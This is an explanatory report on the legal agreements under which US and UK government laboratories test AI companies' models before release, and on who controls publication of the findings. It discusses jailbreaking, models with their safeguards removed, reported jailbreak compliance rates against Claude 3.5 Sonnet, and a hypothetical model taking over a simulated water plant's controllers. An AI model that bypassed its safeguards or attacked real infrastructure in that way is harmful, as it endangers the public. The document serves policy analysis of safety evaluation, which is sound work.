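# Agreements that let government laboratories test AI companies' models, and who controls the findings

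## Why government testers need an agreement, and what it has to settle

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google let a small number of outsiders test new AI models for dangerous capabilities before release. Some testers work for private organisations. Others work for governments, which want to learn before the public does whether a model can help someone break into a computer network or build a biological weapon. The main American government tester is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a research agency of the Commerce Department. The Energy Department's national laboratories also test models, as does Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI).

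Government testers work mostly by agreement with the developer, the company that builds and owns the model. The developer gives them access, and the agreement sets what they may examine, for how long, and who hears about the results. The text of many agreements is secret, so outsiders often know that a test took place but not who had the power to publish the results.

### Why a tester has to ask

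A commercial model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, which the developers of the leading closed models keep on their own servers. Customers send text to those servers and get text back through a website or an application programming interface (API), which lets one program query another. Outsiders have no such access before release, so a government that wants it needs the developer to provide it. Anyone can download and test an open-weight model without asking, but only once the developer has posted the weights.

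Once a model is released, a government tester can open an account like anyone else, but the terms of use restrict what they can test. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* prohibits using its Claude models to facilitate the disruption of critical infrastructure, such as water treatment facilities. It also prohibits "jailbreaking" a model (talking it out of its refusals) without Anthropic's prior authorisation. The policy allows security research on systems that the researcher owns or has permission to attack, so Anthropic would probably not object to an attack on a simulated plant in the tester's own laboratory, though it would object if the tester jailbroke the model without authorisation to do it. Anthropic also writes contracts with looser restrictions for some government customers, but *Exceptions to our Usage Policy* (2026) limited these to models on the second level of the company's own danger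 scale and kept the ban on malicious cyber operations.

OpenAI's rules are similar. Its *Terms of Use* (2026), which cover individual accounts, prohibit bypassing safety mitigations and using programs to extract output, which is how testers run an evaluation of any size. API customers come under the *Business Terms*, which incorporate the company's *Usage Policies*. In those policies, OpenAI reserves all rights to withhold access where it reasonably thinks this necessary to protect its service or other people. The individual terms also send most disputes to arbitration and the rest to courts in San Francisco. NIST said in a 2015 dictionary of agreement terms that it cannot agree to jurisdiction in the courts of a particular state or locality, so a NIST employee could hardly accept OpenAI's individual terms on the agency's behalf.

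The same rules affect private researchers more. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), a paper on independent testing, describes how the risk of losing an account may deter many of them from testing at all, because they need the account for their other work.

Even a tester with full permission would learn too little from the public version. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that guardrails on a released model can hide its capabilities, and that rate limits on queries may prevent enough trials for a statistically significant result. Testers therefore ask for a reduced-safeguard model, in which the developer has removed some or all of the trained refusals and switched off the input and output filters. Ordinary customers will not use this version, but testers want to know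 what a user could do with the model once someone has found a way around its safeguards. Only the developer can supply this version. Developers frequently do so for CAISI, according to a NIST statement reported in May 2026 by ExecutiveGov, a trade publication.

### An invented finding: the water plant

Suppose a developer lends a government laboratory a model with reduced safeguards two months before release. The laboratory has built software that simulates a water treatment plant, including the pumps, the chemical dosing equipment and the controllers, the small industrial computers that run both. The testers give the model access to the simulated plant's office network and ask it to move deeper into the plant's systems. The model reaches the controllers and takes them over.

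The developer needs the full transcripts so it can repair its safeguards or delay the release. Other government agencies would also want to know about the findings. In the United States, these include the Environmental Protection Agency, which looks after the security of water utilities, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which issues warnings about flaws in industrial equipment. The operators of real plants need to know what to disconnect or reconfigure, but not which AI model was involved. The company that makes the controllers needs to know the exact weakness to fix it. The findings also matter to allied governments, because they have plants with the same controllers and their citizens will be able to buy the same model.

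The public also has an interest in knowing that a company is about to sell a model with this ability, and whether the safeguards on the public version hold. It does not need the step-by-step attack, and hardly anyone disputes that publishing it would help attackers. But a developer has other reasons to prefer silence. Charnock and colleagues' list of the risks of granting deeper access includes both leaked bypass methods that could aid adversaries and damage to the developer's reputation if concerning behaviour became public. A confidentiality clause protects against both, so someone who reads only the clause cannot tell which risk the developer had in mind.

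### The instruments, and which of them bind

The most comprehensive type of agreement used in the United States is the cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA). Section 3710a of Title 15 of the U.S. Code defines it as an agreement between one or more federal laboratories and one or more outside parties to carry out specified research that fits the laboratory's mission. Either side may contribute staff, services, equipment, intellectual property or "other resources", which is broad enough to include the loan of a model. The outside party may also contribute money, but the laboratory may not pay the outside party. The head of the agency can reserve 30 days to reject or change an agreement that a laboratory director has negotiated. Each agency must keep a record of all its CRADAs, but section 3710a doesn't require the agency to publish it.

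A CRADA is a contract that binds both sides. Much of the standard text deals with inventions, because Congress designed CRADAs to bring government research to market. According to NIST's web page on CRADAs (2009, last updated September 2025), each party may own what its employees invent, and the outside party gets the first option on a licence to NIST's inventions and to joint ones. These terms matter less than the rules on information when the government is testing a company's finished model.

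A nondisclosure agreement covers only confidentiality. According to NIST's *Collaborative Agreements*, the agency signs such agreements to receive confidential knowledge. Berkeley Lab, one of the Energy Department's laboratories, calls them legal contracts. They require a tester to keep the developer's information confidential, but they do not normally oblige the developer to hand anything over. A laboratory that already has a CRADA can do without a nondisclosure agreement, because the CRADA protects the partner's confidential information, according to a NIST question-and-answer page for its staff.

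Data transfer agreements are narrower still. They set the conditions under which one party may use another's dataset. A laboratory might use one to send its test questions to the developer or to receive the developer's own test records. NIST has similar forms for software and research materials. All of these agreements are normally binding on the narrow matters they cover.

A procurement contract is also binding, but it makes the government a customer. Congress excluded procurement contracts from the definition of a CRADA, so the CRADA statute's rules on information don't apply to purchases. Unless the contract specifies otherwise, an agency that buys access gets the model as it is sold, including its refusals to answer some requests.

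The remaining instrument is the memorandum of understanding (MOU), a written statement of what the parties intend to do together. An MOU is usually not legally binding, so if a developer cuts off access halfway through a test, the government can complain but probably cannot sue. However, whether a document is binding depends more on its wording than on its title. Parties sometimes include a binding confidentiality clause in an MOU that is otherwise non-binding. The testers would then have a legal duty of confidentiality even though the developer had no duty to keep supplying the model. If the text is secret, outsiders cannot tell whether it contains such a clause.

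The type of agreement also affects which law applies. NIST's *Agreement Authorities*, a table of the agreements the agency signs, places its power to make nondisclosure agreements in a different section of title 15 from the one on CRADAs. The special bar on disclosure described next protects a party "participating in a cooperative research and development agreement". A developer that lends its model under a nondisclosure agreement alone has to rely on that contract and on the general law.

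### What US law allows a laboratory to disclose

Section 3710a treats what the developer brings to the work quite differently from what the work produces.

Congress left the parties no choice on the first point. If a laboratory obtains trade secrets or confidential commercial or financial information from its CRADA partner, it may not disclose them, and the U.S. Code sets no end date for the bar. In the water-plant case, the bar would cover the model's weights, its hidden instructions, the method the developer used to remove the safeguards and, until the developer announces it, the release date. The sentence that imposes the bar does not specify which audiences it covers, so it is open to argument whether a briefing to another federal agency counts as disclosure. A careful developer and laboratory would settle this in the agreement.

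The results come under a separate clause. NIST's 2014 template CRADA calls them "CRADA Data" and defines them as recorded information first produced in the performance of the agreement, excluding proprietary information. The director of a government-run laboratory, or the agency if a contractor runs the laboratory, *may* protect such results from dissemination for up to five years after their development. The protection can include exemption from the Freedom of Information Act. It applies only to results that would count as trade secrets or confidential commercial information if the partner had supplied them. An agency can extend the five years to as many as thirty if the nature of the information, such as nuclear technology, could reasonably require protection for that long for it to reach the market.

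Five years is a long time in AI, given that OpenAI released ChatGPT only in November 2022. Using the clause is also optional, so a laboratory could publish its water-plant result the next morning without breaching it, as long as the report revealed none of the developer's own secrets and the laboratory had not promised to hold it back.

Under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), anyone may request a federal agency's records, and the agency must release them unless an exemption applies. Exemption 1 covers information properly classified under an executive order in the interest of national defence or foreign policy. Exemption 3 covers matters that another statute specifically exempts. According to the text in a *Statutory Appendix* filed at the Supreme Court, that statute must either leave the agency no discretion or set particular criteria for what to withhold. The Department of Justice's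 *Statutes Found to Qualify Under Exemption 3 of the FOIA* (2025) includes section 3710a(c), citing district court decisions of 1996 and 2002, but its description quotes only the bar on disclosing the partner's own secrets and not the five-year option for results.

According to the Department of Justice's *Guide to the Freedom of Information Act*, Exemption 4 protects trade secrets, as well as commercial or financial information that is confidential and "obtained from a person". A result that the government's own staff produced does not obviously count as obtained from a person, at least where it reveals nothing that the developer supplied. This is why Congress, in section 3710a, treated such a result as if it had come from the partner, which lets laboratories withhold some information that Exemption 4 alone might not cover.

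The developer could argue that the water-plant finding passes the test because a company keeps such results to itself before a launch, and because they bear directly on the sale of its product. The Supreme Court's 2019 ruling in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader* would give it some support. According to FOIA Wiki's *Exemption 4*, the Court held that information can be "confidential" without any showing of competitive harm. A journalist asking for the report could answer that a weakness in a water plant's controllers is not commercial information about an AI company. Both arguments seem sound for different sentences of the report, which would point towards releasing part of it. The Congressional Research Service's *The Freedom of Information Act and Nondisclosure Provisions in Other Federal Laws* (2010) confirms that an agency which cannot release a whole record must consider whether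 it can release some.

FOIA exemptions mostly allow an agency to withhold information but don't require it to, as the American Society of Access Professionals' *Exemption 4* (2024) notes. Business secrets are different because of the Trade Secrets Act (18 U.S.C. § 1905), which makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose certain confidential information they learn through their work "to any extent not authorized by law". NASA's *Disclosure of Confidential Information* reproduces that wording from an older version of the act. The Department of Justice's *Protection Of Government Property*, an archived guide for prosecutors, gives trade secrets, processes and operations as examples of the information covered. The penalty is loss of the job and a fine, up to a year in prison, or both. A government tester who is unsure whether a detail belongs to the developer therefore has a strong personal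 reason to leave it out.

An employee who thinks it is dangerous to keep a finding secret has a narrow option. NIST's standard nondisclosure form preserves the right to report a "substantial and specific danger to public health or safety" to an inspector general, the internal watchdog of a federal agency. The water-plant finding might well qualify, but reporting it to an inspector general would not by itself inform the plant's operators or the public.

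### Three grounds for silence

An agency may decline to discuss a test because the developer's information is confidential, because the laboratory has chosen not to discuss it, or because the information is classified. Outsiders can easily confuse these reasons, and the difference matters because a different person can lift each restriction.

The developer can waive its own confidentiality and let the laboratory name the model and describe how the developer had altered the safeguards. Where the laboratory is using its discretion over results, the director or the agency decides, and the developer's wish to keep a result quiet matters only as much as they, or the agreement, allow. An official who says the law forbids publishing such a result overstates the law, unless the result also contains information from the developer.

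Officials might classify the water-plant finding because the attack would work on real plants, or because the simulation drew on intelligence about how a foreign state attacks them. Neither the laboratory nor the developer could then release it, even if both agreed. If the developer employs nobody with the right clearance, it might not learn the details of what its own model did. Most staff at the plants' operators and the equipment maker also lack clearance, so those companies could not learn the details unless officials prepared an unclassified version.

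A single test report can include a description of the altered model, which belongs to the developer; the success rate, which is a result; and the intelligence behind the scenario, which is classified. A laboratory that wanted to warn the operators could in principle remove what it can't share and send them the rest, but the agreement determines whether it has the time and permission to do so.

### Four questions for any agreement

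*What access does the tester get?* Charnock and colleagues distinguish three levels. With black-box access, the tester can question the model and read its answers, and sometimes its written reasoning. Grey-box access also lets the tester see some of the model's internal workings, such as the probability it assigns to each possible next word, and train it further on the tester's own data. With white-box access, the tester can see everything. Deeper access reduces the chance of missing a dangerous ability but increases the risk that secrets leak. The water-plant finding needs only black-box access, but to a version with reduced safeguards. The public version might have refused at the first step, and the laboratory would then have reported that it saw no attack, which would have been true but misleading.

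*When does access begin, and how long does it last?* UK AISI and Apollo Research, a private evaluator, had a week or less with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release, whereas the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. A week is long enough to run existing tests but hardly long enough to build a new one, such as a simulated water plant. The drawback of longer access is that the developer may keep changing the model, so that the version tested differs from the one released. The parties also have to decide whether access continues after release. Without continued access, the laboratory cannot check whether the developer's fixes work.

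The agreement has to settle who may see each side's data. Tests on the developer's servers can expose the government's questions to the developer, which is a problem if the questions reveal what the government fears. Within the government, access to the developer's data may be limited to very few people. NIST tells its researchers that they may not share a company's confidential information even with NIST colleagues in another division doing similar research, if those colleagues have not signed the nondisclosure agreement. Under such a rule, the laboratory could tell other agencies and allied governments about the water plant's controllers only if the agreement names those recipients, the developer later consents, or the laboratory can describe the problem without using anything the developer gave it.

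If the parties to a CRADA don't specify who may publish the findings, the statute's defaults apply. The laboratory must keep the developer's secrets confidential, but it may publish the rest or withhold some of it for up to five years. A developer that wants more control has to negotiate for it, usually through publication review, which gives a party time to read the draft before publication. Under mild terms, the developer may remove only its own confidential information, so the public can still learn, for example, that an unreleased model took over a simulated water plant. Stronger terms let the developer block the report, in which case the public would learn of that result only if the company about to sell the model agreed.

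## The NIST consortium agreement, clause by clause

In November 2023, NIST invited organisations to join a consortium that would develop ways of measuring AI systems. The planned work, described in NIST's notice *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium* (2023), included benchmarks for potentially harmful capabilities. Members had to sign a CRADA unless the law prevented it. NIST later put a template of the agreement on its website, labelled an "evaluation copy" and dated December 2023. It is a complete CRADA for AI research.

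The consortium includes direct competitors. NIST's member list, updated in October 2026, names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and SpaceXAI, which develops the Grok models. It also names private evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research, and one federal agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. A developer deciding what to contribute has to consider what its rivals might learn as well as what NIST might publish.

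NIST has used many of the same terms in other fields. Its 2026 sample agreement for a food-testing consortium shows how NIST words these terms and what they might mean in practice, though it doesn't bind any AI developer.

### What counts as proprietary information

Clause 4.1 of the AI template defines proprietary information and lists six exceptions. The definition matters because a member who reads a draft publication under this agreement may object only on the ground that it reveals such information.

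Clause 4.1 of the food agreement also has six exceptions. NIST defines proprietary information there as scientific, business or financial information "developed exclusively at private expense", which may include trade secrets. Information is excluded if the government already had it, develops it independently, or receives it from someone with no duty to keep it confidential. It is also excluded if it becomes public through no fault of the government, if the member gives it to a third party without requiring confidentiality, or if the government discloses it with the member's written approval.

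Under this wording, a developer that described an unreleased model to a customer without a nondisclosure agreement would lose protection for whatever it described. If a newspaper obtained the model's name and release date, NIST would no longer have to keep those two facts secret, but it would still have to protect the weights and the hidden instructions. The exception for independent work is harder to apply to AI. A tester might discover a way around a model's safeguards without any hint from the developer, but only by using access the developer provided. The developer could argue that such a discovery was not independent. NIST could reply that its own staff made the discovery, so it is a research result and not the developer's information.

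### Who may publish, and when

Under clause 4.4, NIST and the member exchange the results of their joint work. The food agreement extends this to all recorded data that either side first produces under the research plan. If the AI clause is equally broad, a developer would receive not just a summary but NIST's full test records, which it needs to repair a safeguard. NIST would also receive the developer's records of any tests that formed part of the plan.

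Before NIST publishes, members have 30 days to check the draft for proprietary information. A member can, for example, ask NIST to remove a description of its unreleased software. NIST might also listen to a member who finds the results embarrassing, disagrees with the method, or objects to publication in the week of a product launch, but the clause gives members no right to stop publication for those reasons.

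Clause 4.5 restricts the members more than it restricts NIST. A member may publish its own results only after NIST has published. The food agreement suggests that one reason for this order is to keep members anonymous. NIST plans to publish all the members' food-testing results together, with a code in place of each member's name. If one laboratory published its own figures first, readers could match them to a code and identify that laboratory's results.

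The AI clause gives NIST no deadline. Suppose a university runs tests for the consortium and sends NIST the results. NIST then reorganises, the responsible staff leave, and nobody finishes the joint report. The university still can't publish, because NIST hasn't published and a delay doesn't count as permission, however long it lasts. A doctoral student whose thesis depended on the data would be in serious difficulty.

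Leaving the consortium might not free a member to publish. In the food agreement, the ban on disclosure runs until the collective results are first published, even if the member's agreement ends first. If NIST read the AI clause the same way, it could argue that a former member must also wait. The university could press NIST to publish, or repeat the tests outside the consortium with its own money and publish those results. An outsider could request NIST's copy of the results under the Freedom of Information Act, although NIST might be able to withhold some of them for up to five years under the CRADA statute. Members of the food consortium sit on a steering committee, but they cannot outvote NIST, because its manager has final authority over every decision.

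The consortium's record gives members some reason to worry about this. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* (May 2026) reported that NIST had not publicly shared records of the group's meetings, goals or accomplishments. That is hard to reconcile with NIST's promise in its 2023 notice that the consortium's work would be "open and transparent", but it doesn't show that any member was unable to publish finished results.

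The food agreement also shows that NIST can restrict its own right to publish. Section 3710a makes the five-year protection of results optional, but in this agreement NIST promises it for commercially sensitive data it generates using a member's contribution, unless the member agrees in writing to disclosure. An AI developer would find this promise far more valuable than a 30-day review, because almost everything a tester learns about a model comes from using it. The two sides could then disagree about what counts as commercial information, as happens under the Freedom of Information Act.

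### Inventions, and the ban on taking a model apart

Clause 5.1 of the AI template differs from NIST's usual CRADA terms on ownership. It dedicates inventions to the public domain, so anyone may use them without paying or asking permission.

The CRADA statute requires a laboratory to offer its partner an option on a licence, so NIST must reconcile a public-domain rule with this requirement. In the food agreement, the member acknowledges receiving the offer and declines it. Both sides also promise not to seek patents.

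Putting inventions in the public domain suits a group that writes shared measurement methods, because NIST can recommend a test without worrying that a member will later charge everyone to use it. But this rule also discourages members from contributing their best ideas. If Anthropic and NIST invented a better way to detect attempts to misuse a model, OpenAI and Google could use it immediately. A developer with a promising technique would probably finish the work by itself before discussing it in a consortium meeting.

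Clause 5.3 prohibits modifying or reverse engineering what members contribute. NIST has used similar language for laboratory equipment and food samples, where it is fairly clear what taking something apart means. It is less clear how the clause applies to an AI model.

Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on new data, changes the model's weights and so appears to count as modification. On a plain reading of clause 5.3, a tester would therefore need specific permission to fine-tune a contributed model. This is a serious restriction for safety testers, because fine-tuning is one way to remove a model's trained refusals. The developer could make a version with reduced safeguards itself and contribute that.

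Inspecting a model's internal workings might count as reverse engineering, which roughly means working out how a finished product functions. Researchers try to do this when they study which parts of a network become active as it plans a cyberattack, though they could reply that they are measuring the model's behaviour and not trying to copy it. Ordinary questioning could also raise the issue if a tester sent millions of queries and used the answers to train an imitation.

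Using prompts to get past a model's refusals is easier to defend, because the tester changes only the input text, not the weights. The clause therefore fits black-box testing better than the deeper access Charnock and colleagues recommend. The food version allows exceptions specified in the agreement, and an AI research plan could do the same by naming the permitted forms of fine-tuning or inspection.

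### Leaving, licences and liability

Clause 6.2 lets a party terminate the agreement on 30 days' notice. A developer that dislikes the direction of the research can therefore withdraw within a month. NIST can leave on the same terms but has less to gain, since the developer controls the model. If a laboratory has two months of access before a launch, the notice period is half of its testing time.

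Clause 7.1 makes the CRADA prevail over a developer's click-through licence, the standard terms that a user accepts by ticking a box. A NIST employee can therefore tick the box without binding NIST to terms such as a ban on jailbreaking or a choice of local courts. The clause probably works only against companies that have signed the CRADA. If a developer supplied its model through the cloud service of a firm that hadn't signed, that firm could still try to enforce its own terms.

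Even with the override, the CRADA's own ban on modification still applies. A tester might be exempt from a developer's usage policy that prohibits jailbreaking and still have no permission to fine-tune the model.

Clause 7.2 deals with indemnity, a promise to cover another party's losses. Commercial software terms often require this promise from the customer, but federal agencies generally can't make an open-ended one because the Antideficiency Act prohibits them from committing money that Congress has not provided. Any indemnity in a federal research agreement therefore normally comes from the outside party. If a model under test got out of a simulation and damaged a company's network, the company could sue the developer under ordinary law. If government staff had been careless, it could also try to claim under the Federal Tort Claims Act, which allows some lawsuits against the United States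 for its employees' negligence.

### Why the water-plant finding falls outside

Clause 4.6 is the most important clause for dangerous-capability testing. It excludes results on specific models that may raise national security concerns and leaves them to separate agreements.

The clause still leaves the consortium plenty to do. Members could discuss how to build a realistic simulation of a water treatment plant, how to score an attack that only partly succeeds, and how many attempts a tester needs before drawing a conclusion, because these questions of method don't depend on any one model. A benchmark score for an old, harmless model would also raise no concern, so the ordinary publication rules would cover it.

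The water-plant finding is different because it concerns one developer's unreleased model, and a foreign government or criminal group could try the same attack on a real plant. Clause 4.6 excludes results that *may* raise concerns from the consortium agreement, so the laboratory doesn't have to prove that the attack would succeed outside the simulation. The finding easily meets this test, so the agreement doesn't cover it.

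As a result, the relatively open publication rules no longer apply. Under clause 4.5, the developer could have removed its own secrets from NIST's report but could not have blocked the rest. A separate agreement might give the developer the same limited review, or might require the developer's consent to every sentence. In August 2024, NIST announced that OpenAI and Anthropic had each signed a separate memorandum of understanding with the US AI Safety Institute (*U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*).

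The exclusion makes sense for two reasons. First, the consortium has included more than 280 organisations, among them competing developers and foreign universities. The food agreement bans disclosure of unpublished results to third parties, except fellow members, and a similar rule would be reckless if the result were a working attack on water plants. Second, members sign common terms. In the food consortium, NIST requires every member with a CRADA to accept the same amendments. A developer that wants special rules for its unreleased weights would struggle to get them in an agreement that must also suit a library, a tractor manufacturer and a bank.

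The consortium's rule that NIST publishes first would also have suited a pre-release test badly. A developer often publishes a system card, a report on a model's capabilities and safeguards, on the day it releases the model. If clause 4.5 had covered the water-plant test, the developer could not have included the result in its system card until NIST had published. If NIST had been slow to publish, the developer would have had to stay silent about a danger it wanted to disclose.

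But the exclusion also means that this public agreement does not cover the findings the public has most reason to want. Anyone can read clause 4.5 and confirm that it gives members no veto, but if the agreement covering those findings is secret, outsiders cannot check whether it gives the developer one.

The case would be more awkward if NIST found the danger by accident. Suppose a developer contributed a model for a study of documentation, and a NIST researcher noticed that it could attack industrial controllers. Clause 4.6 would exclude the result from the consortium, even if the developer and NIST had no separate agreement covering it. The statutory bar on disclosing a CRADA partner's secrets would probably still protect what the developer had supplied as a party to a CRADA. But there would be no agreed rule for publishing the rest of the finding. NIST would have to negotiate one after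 the discovery, when the developer would have much more to lose from disclosure than at the start.

### ARIA, an agreement that leaves publication to NIST

NIST has also published the terms of a much simpler arrangement, used in its research programme Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA). In ARIA, people try out AI applications while NIST records what happens. The *Data Transfer Agreement for Proprietary Software, Proprietary Data, and Non-Proprietary Data* sets the terms for companies that submit an AI application.

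The application stays on the company's own servers. The company gives NIST login details and a small piece of connecting software, which NIST uses to build a website where test users can talk to the application. NIST gets no administrator rights and no other access to the company's systems. A contractor manages the users and removes their personal details from the records before passing the records to NIST.

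The agreement treats the login details and connecting software as proprietary. NIST may use them only for the research and must delete them within 60 days of the project's end, except for one copy kept to show that it followed the rules. The agreement treats the application's answers as non-proprietary from the start. NIST may, at its discretion, publish those answers, the users' questions, the assessors' scores and its own analysis. It may also share the answers and results with other companies that have submitted applications.

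The company has no 30-day review and no veto. It may also record the conversations, so it can see every question NIST's testers ask. At the end of the project it may publish its own application's answers but not the questions. Unlike a consortium member, it therefore doesn't have to wait for NIST to publish. If the company withdraws on 30 days' notice, NIST must stop using the application but may still use the answers it has already collected. The agreement expires on 1 February 2027.

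NIST signs this agreement under its general research powers, not under the CRADA statute, so a company can't rely on the agreement for the statutory protection that CRADA partners receive. The company loses little without that protection, because the sensitive parts of its system never leave its servers.

ARIA could not have produced the water-plant finding. The agreement covers applications that converse in text, in three scenarios that NIST calls TV Spoilers, Meal Planner and Path Finder. The testers include red teamers, people who deliberately try to make the system misbehave, but they have no simulated computer network for it to attack. NIST also states that it will not use ARIA for oversight or certification. A company risks little by letting NIST publish freely when the worst likely result is that its chatbot reveals the end of a television series. The agreement shows that remote access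 and free publication can be combined, but not that a developer would accept the same terms for a test of cyberattacks.

### What changed in 2026

By March 2026, the consortium's web page already used a new name, the NIST AI Consortium. The formal change came on 29 May, when NIST announced a wider scope and invited new members. The 2023 notice had described a project on "safe and trustworthy" AI. The 2026 announcement stressed measurement, innovation and adoption, and listed promoting the use of American AI among the group's aims.

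NIST set up six task groups. They cover draft standards for testing, methods of labelling AI risks for ARIA, evaluation methods in general, the use of language models in intelligence analysis, documentation templates, and chemical and biological security. The chemical and biological security group revives an earlier one, and NIST describes its task as sharing approaches to measurement and evaluation. That would fit the distinction in clause 4.6 between general methods and results on a specific model. None of the six groups deals mainly with cyberattacks.

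Existing members did not have to apply again, but NIST wanted them to accept new terms. In its May announcement, NIST told them that they must sign an amendment, but in the official notice published the same day, it said only that they "may be asked" to (NIST, 2026). Under the food agreement, NIST can immediately end the participation of a member that doesn't sign an amendment in time. The AI consortium's member list had about 190 names in October 2026, down from the more than 280 organisations that NIST had previously claimed. Some of the drop may be due to members not signing the amendment, but NIST doesn't explain it in the list.

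A new term in the amended CRADA limits members' public statements about the consortium to a fixed paragraph, according to NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs*, published in July 2026. NIST warns that it will take "appropriate action" if members go further. Members may repost news about the consortium on social media only if it came from NIST, and they must send drafts of opinion articles to NIST for clearance. NIST presumably means articles about the consortium. If it meant articles about AI policy in general, members such as the Future of Life Institute and the World Privacy Forum would need a government agency's approval for their ordinary work.

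The fixed paragraph also includes the sentence "NIST does not evaluate commercial products under this Consortium", which is another reason to think the water-plant test could not take place there. A developer could argue that an unreleased model is not yet a commercial product, but NIST seems unlikely to have chosen those words to allow pre-release testing.

The 2026 terms may treat national security research differently from clause 4.6. PolicyRisk's *NIST Rebrands AI Safety Group and Opens Doors Wider* (2026), a third-party summary of the official notice, describes separate groups for this research. NIST would decide at its sole discretion which members could take part, and would set extra security requirements after the consortium's launch. If the summary is accurate, NIST could bring some sensitive research under the consortium's name while keeping most members out of it. The summary doesn't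 indicate who would control the results.

NIST has also weakened its promise of openness. In its 2023 notice, it said the work would "be open and transparent and provide a hub for interested parties". On the joining page, updated in October 2026, NIST says only that the work will "provide a hub for interested parties", who will now develop a measurement science for "super intelligence". It promises the full list of activities, goals and outcomes to members only. Red teaming, AI safety and fairness no longer appear on the list of expertise that NIST wants members to bring.

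NIST doesn't say in its announcements or FAQs whether the amendment changed the rule that members publish after NIST, or the exclusion in clause 4.6. The joining page offers the current CRADA template to "qualifying applicants". In August 2026, NIST created a web page, *Sample CRADA* (2026), which consists of images under a heading that doesn't identify the consortium. It may be for the AI consortium, whose activities NIST expected to resume that month, or for the food consortium NIST was setting up at about the same time.

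## The US testing centre's agreements with five developers

Because the consortium agreement excludes dangerous results on specific models, the centre needs separate agreements to test for them. By May 2026 it had agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST announced all five agreements without including their text, so outsiders have to infer many of the terms from the published results and who published them.

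### From two developers to five

According to NIST, the MOUs with OpenAI and Anthropic, announced on 29 August 2024, set up a framework for the US institute to receive major new models before and after their public release. The institute also planned to work with UK AISI to suggest safety improvements to both companies. TechRepublic's *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* quotes a post by Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, in which he recalled that UK AISI had already run a pre-deployment test on Claude 3.5 Sonnet earlier that year.

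The word "framework" suggests that the parties may settle the details of each test, such as the dates and the model version, in separate documents, though NIST doesn't mention any.

Both MOUs changed under the Trump administration. NIST said in May 2026 that the parties had renegotiated them to reflect the commerce secretary's directives and America's AI Action Plan, the White House's AI policy programme. NIST did not say when this happened, but the White House published the plan in July 2025, so the new terms are probably no older than that. BABL AI's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Partners with Anthropic and OpenAI* (2024), a news item with a later update, dates the new MOUs to August 2025, but this is unconfirmed.

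The agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed on 5 May 2026. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) quoted a spokesperson as saying that the older partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic were "ongoing and reflect updated MOUs". NIST called the three new documents only "agreements", so they could be MOUs, CRADAs or something else.

The type of agreement matters because the CRADA statute's rules on secrets and results apply only under a CRADA. Without a CRADA, NIST would have weaker grounds for refusing a journalist's request for a result its own staff produced.

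### What NIST has stated about the terms

NIST's announcement of 5 May 2026, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, is the fullest official description of the agreements. According to NIST, they allow CAISI to evaluate models before and after public release and to do other research.

Some of the announcement describes what happens in practice rather than what anyone has promised. For example, it states that developers "frequently" supply models with reduced safeguards, but doesn't specify whether a developer may refuse or whether one of the five always refuses.

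Testers from other agencies may take part in the evaluations. They regularly give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, an interagency group of experts on AI and national security that CAISI convenes. Government staff outside CAISI may therefore see a developer's model, but NIST doesn't list the agencies in the announcement or describe what their staff must sign.

The agreements also "support testing in classified environments". NIST doesn't say whether any such test has taken place or where the model would run. If testers in a secure room query a model on the developer's servers, the developer can cut them off. If the developer installs the weights on government computers, it can no longer see the testers' queries and has to trust the government to delete the model afterwards.

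The agreements do not appear to give CAISI any power over a model's release. NIST said they support information-sharing and "voluntary product improvements", so the developer decides what to do about a finding. NIST also said it drafted the agreements to be flexible enough to respond to advances in AI. They might therefore leave most details, such as the length of access, to be negotiated for each model.

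NIST's announcements leave open several terms that would matter in a dispute:

- how long before release a developer must provide access, and for how long (the 30-day access period in the unpublished White House framework belongs to a separate arrangement)
- whether a developer must offer every major model or may choose which ones CAISI sees
- how long CAISI and other agencies may keep transcripts and other test data
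- whether a developer may review a draft report and, if so, whether it may block the report or only remove its own secrets
- how either side can end the agreement, and whether CAISI may publish results from a test that the developer has cut short

The consortium template covers some of these points for its own members, with 30 days for review and 30 days' notice to leave. The announcements do not indicate that the five developers accepted the same terms.

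### The joint reports of late 2024

The US institute and UK AISI published two joint reports under the original agreements. The reports are the best public evidence of how the agreements worked.

The first report covered an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) wrote that they had "a limited period of access" before release, but did not say how long. In that time, staff piloted their tests, corrected faults in the prompts and test environments, ran the full set and wrote up the results. The tests covered biology, cyberattacks, software development and the strength of the model's safeguards. The institutes warned that real users would probably find further ways to improve the model's performance and bypass its safeguards, and that a longer test would have supported firmer conclusions.

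NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* reports that the model solved 32.5% of 40 public hacking challenges in the American test, slightly below the 35% solved by the best comparison model.

The findings on safeguards were much less favourable to Anthropic. UK AISI used an attack it had developed against the model's previous version. On a public set of harmful requests, the new version complied 77.8% of the time. When the testers tried each request five times, it complied at least once with 97.8% of them. UK AISI concluded that the safeguards would not reliably stop a determined person from getting answers to malicious queries, but added that earlier research had found similar weaknesses in other companies' models.

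US AISI and UK AISI published these rates but did not identify the attacks, using labels such as "Known Attack #1" instead. This shows that a government tester can tell the public how often a safeguard fails without revealing how to defeat it. UK AISI also withheld all its biology findings, without giving a reason in the report.

Anthropic received the initial findings before it released the model on 22 October 2024. The public received them on 19 November, four weeks after the release. The report doesn't show whether the MOU let Anthropic block an unflattering report.

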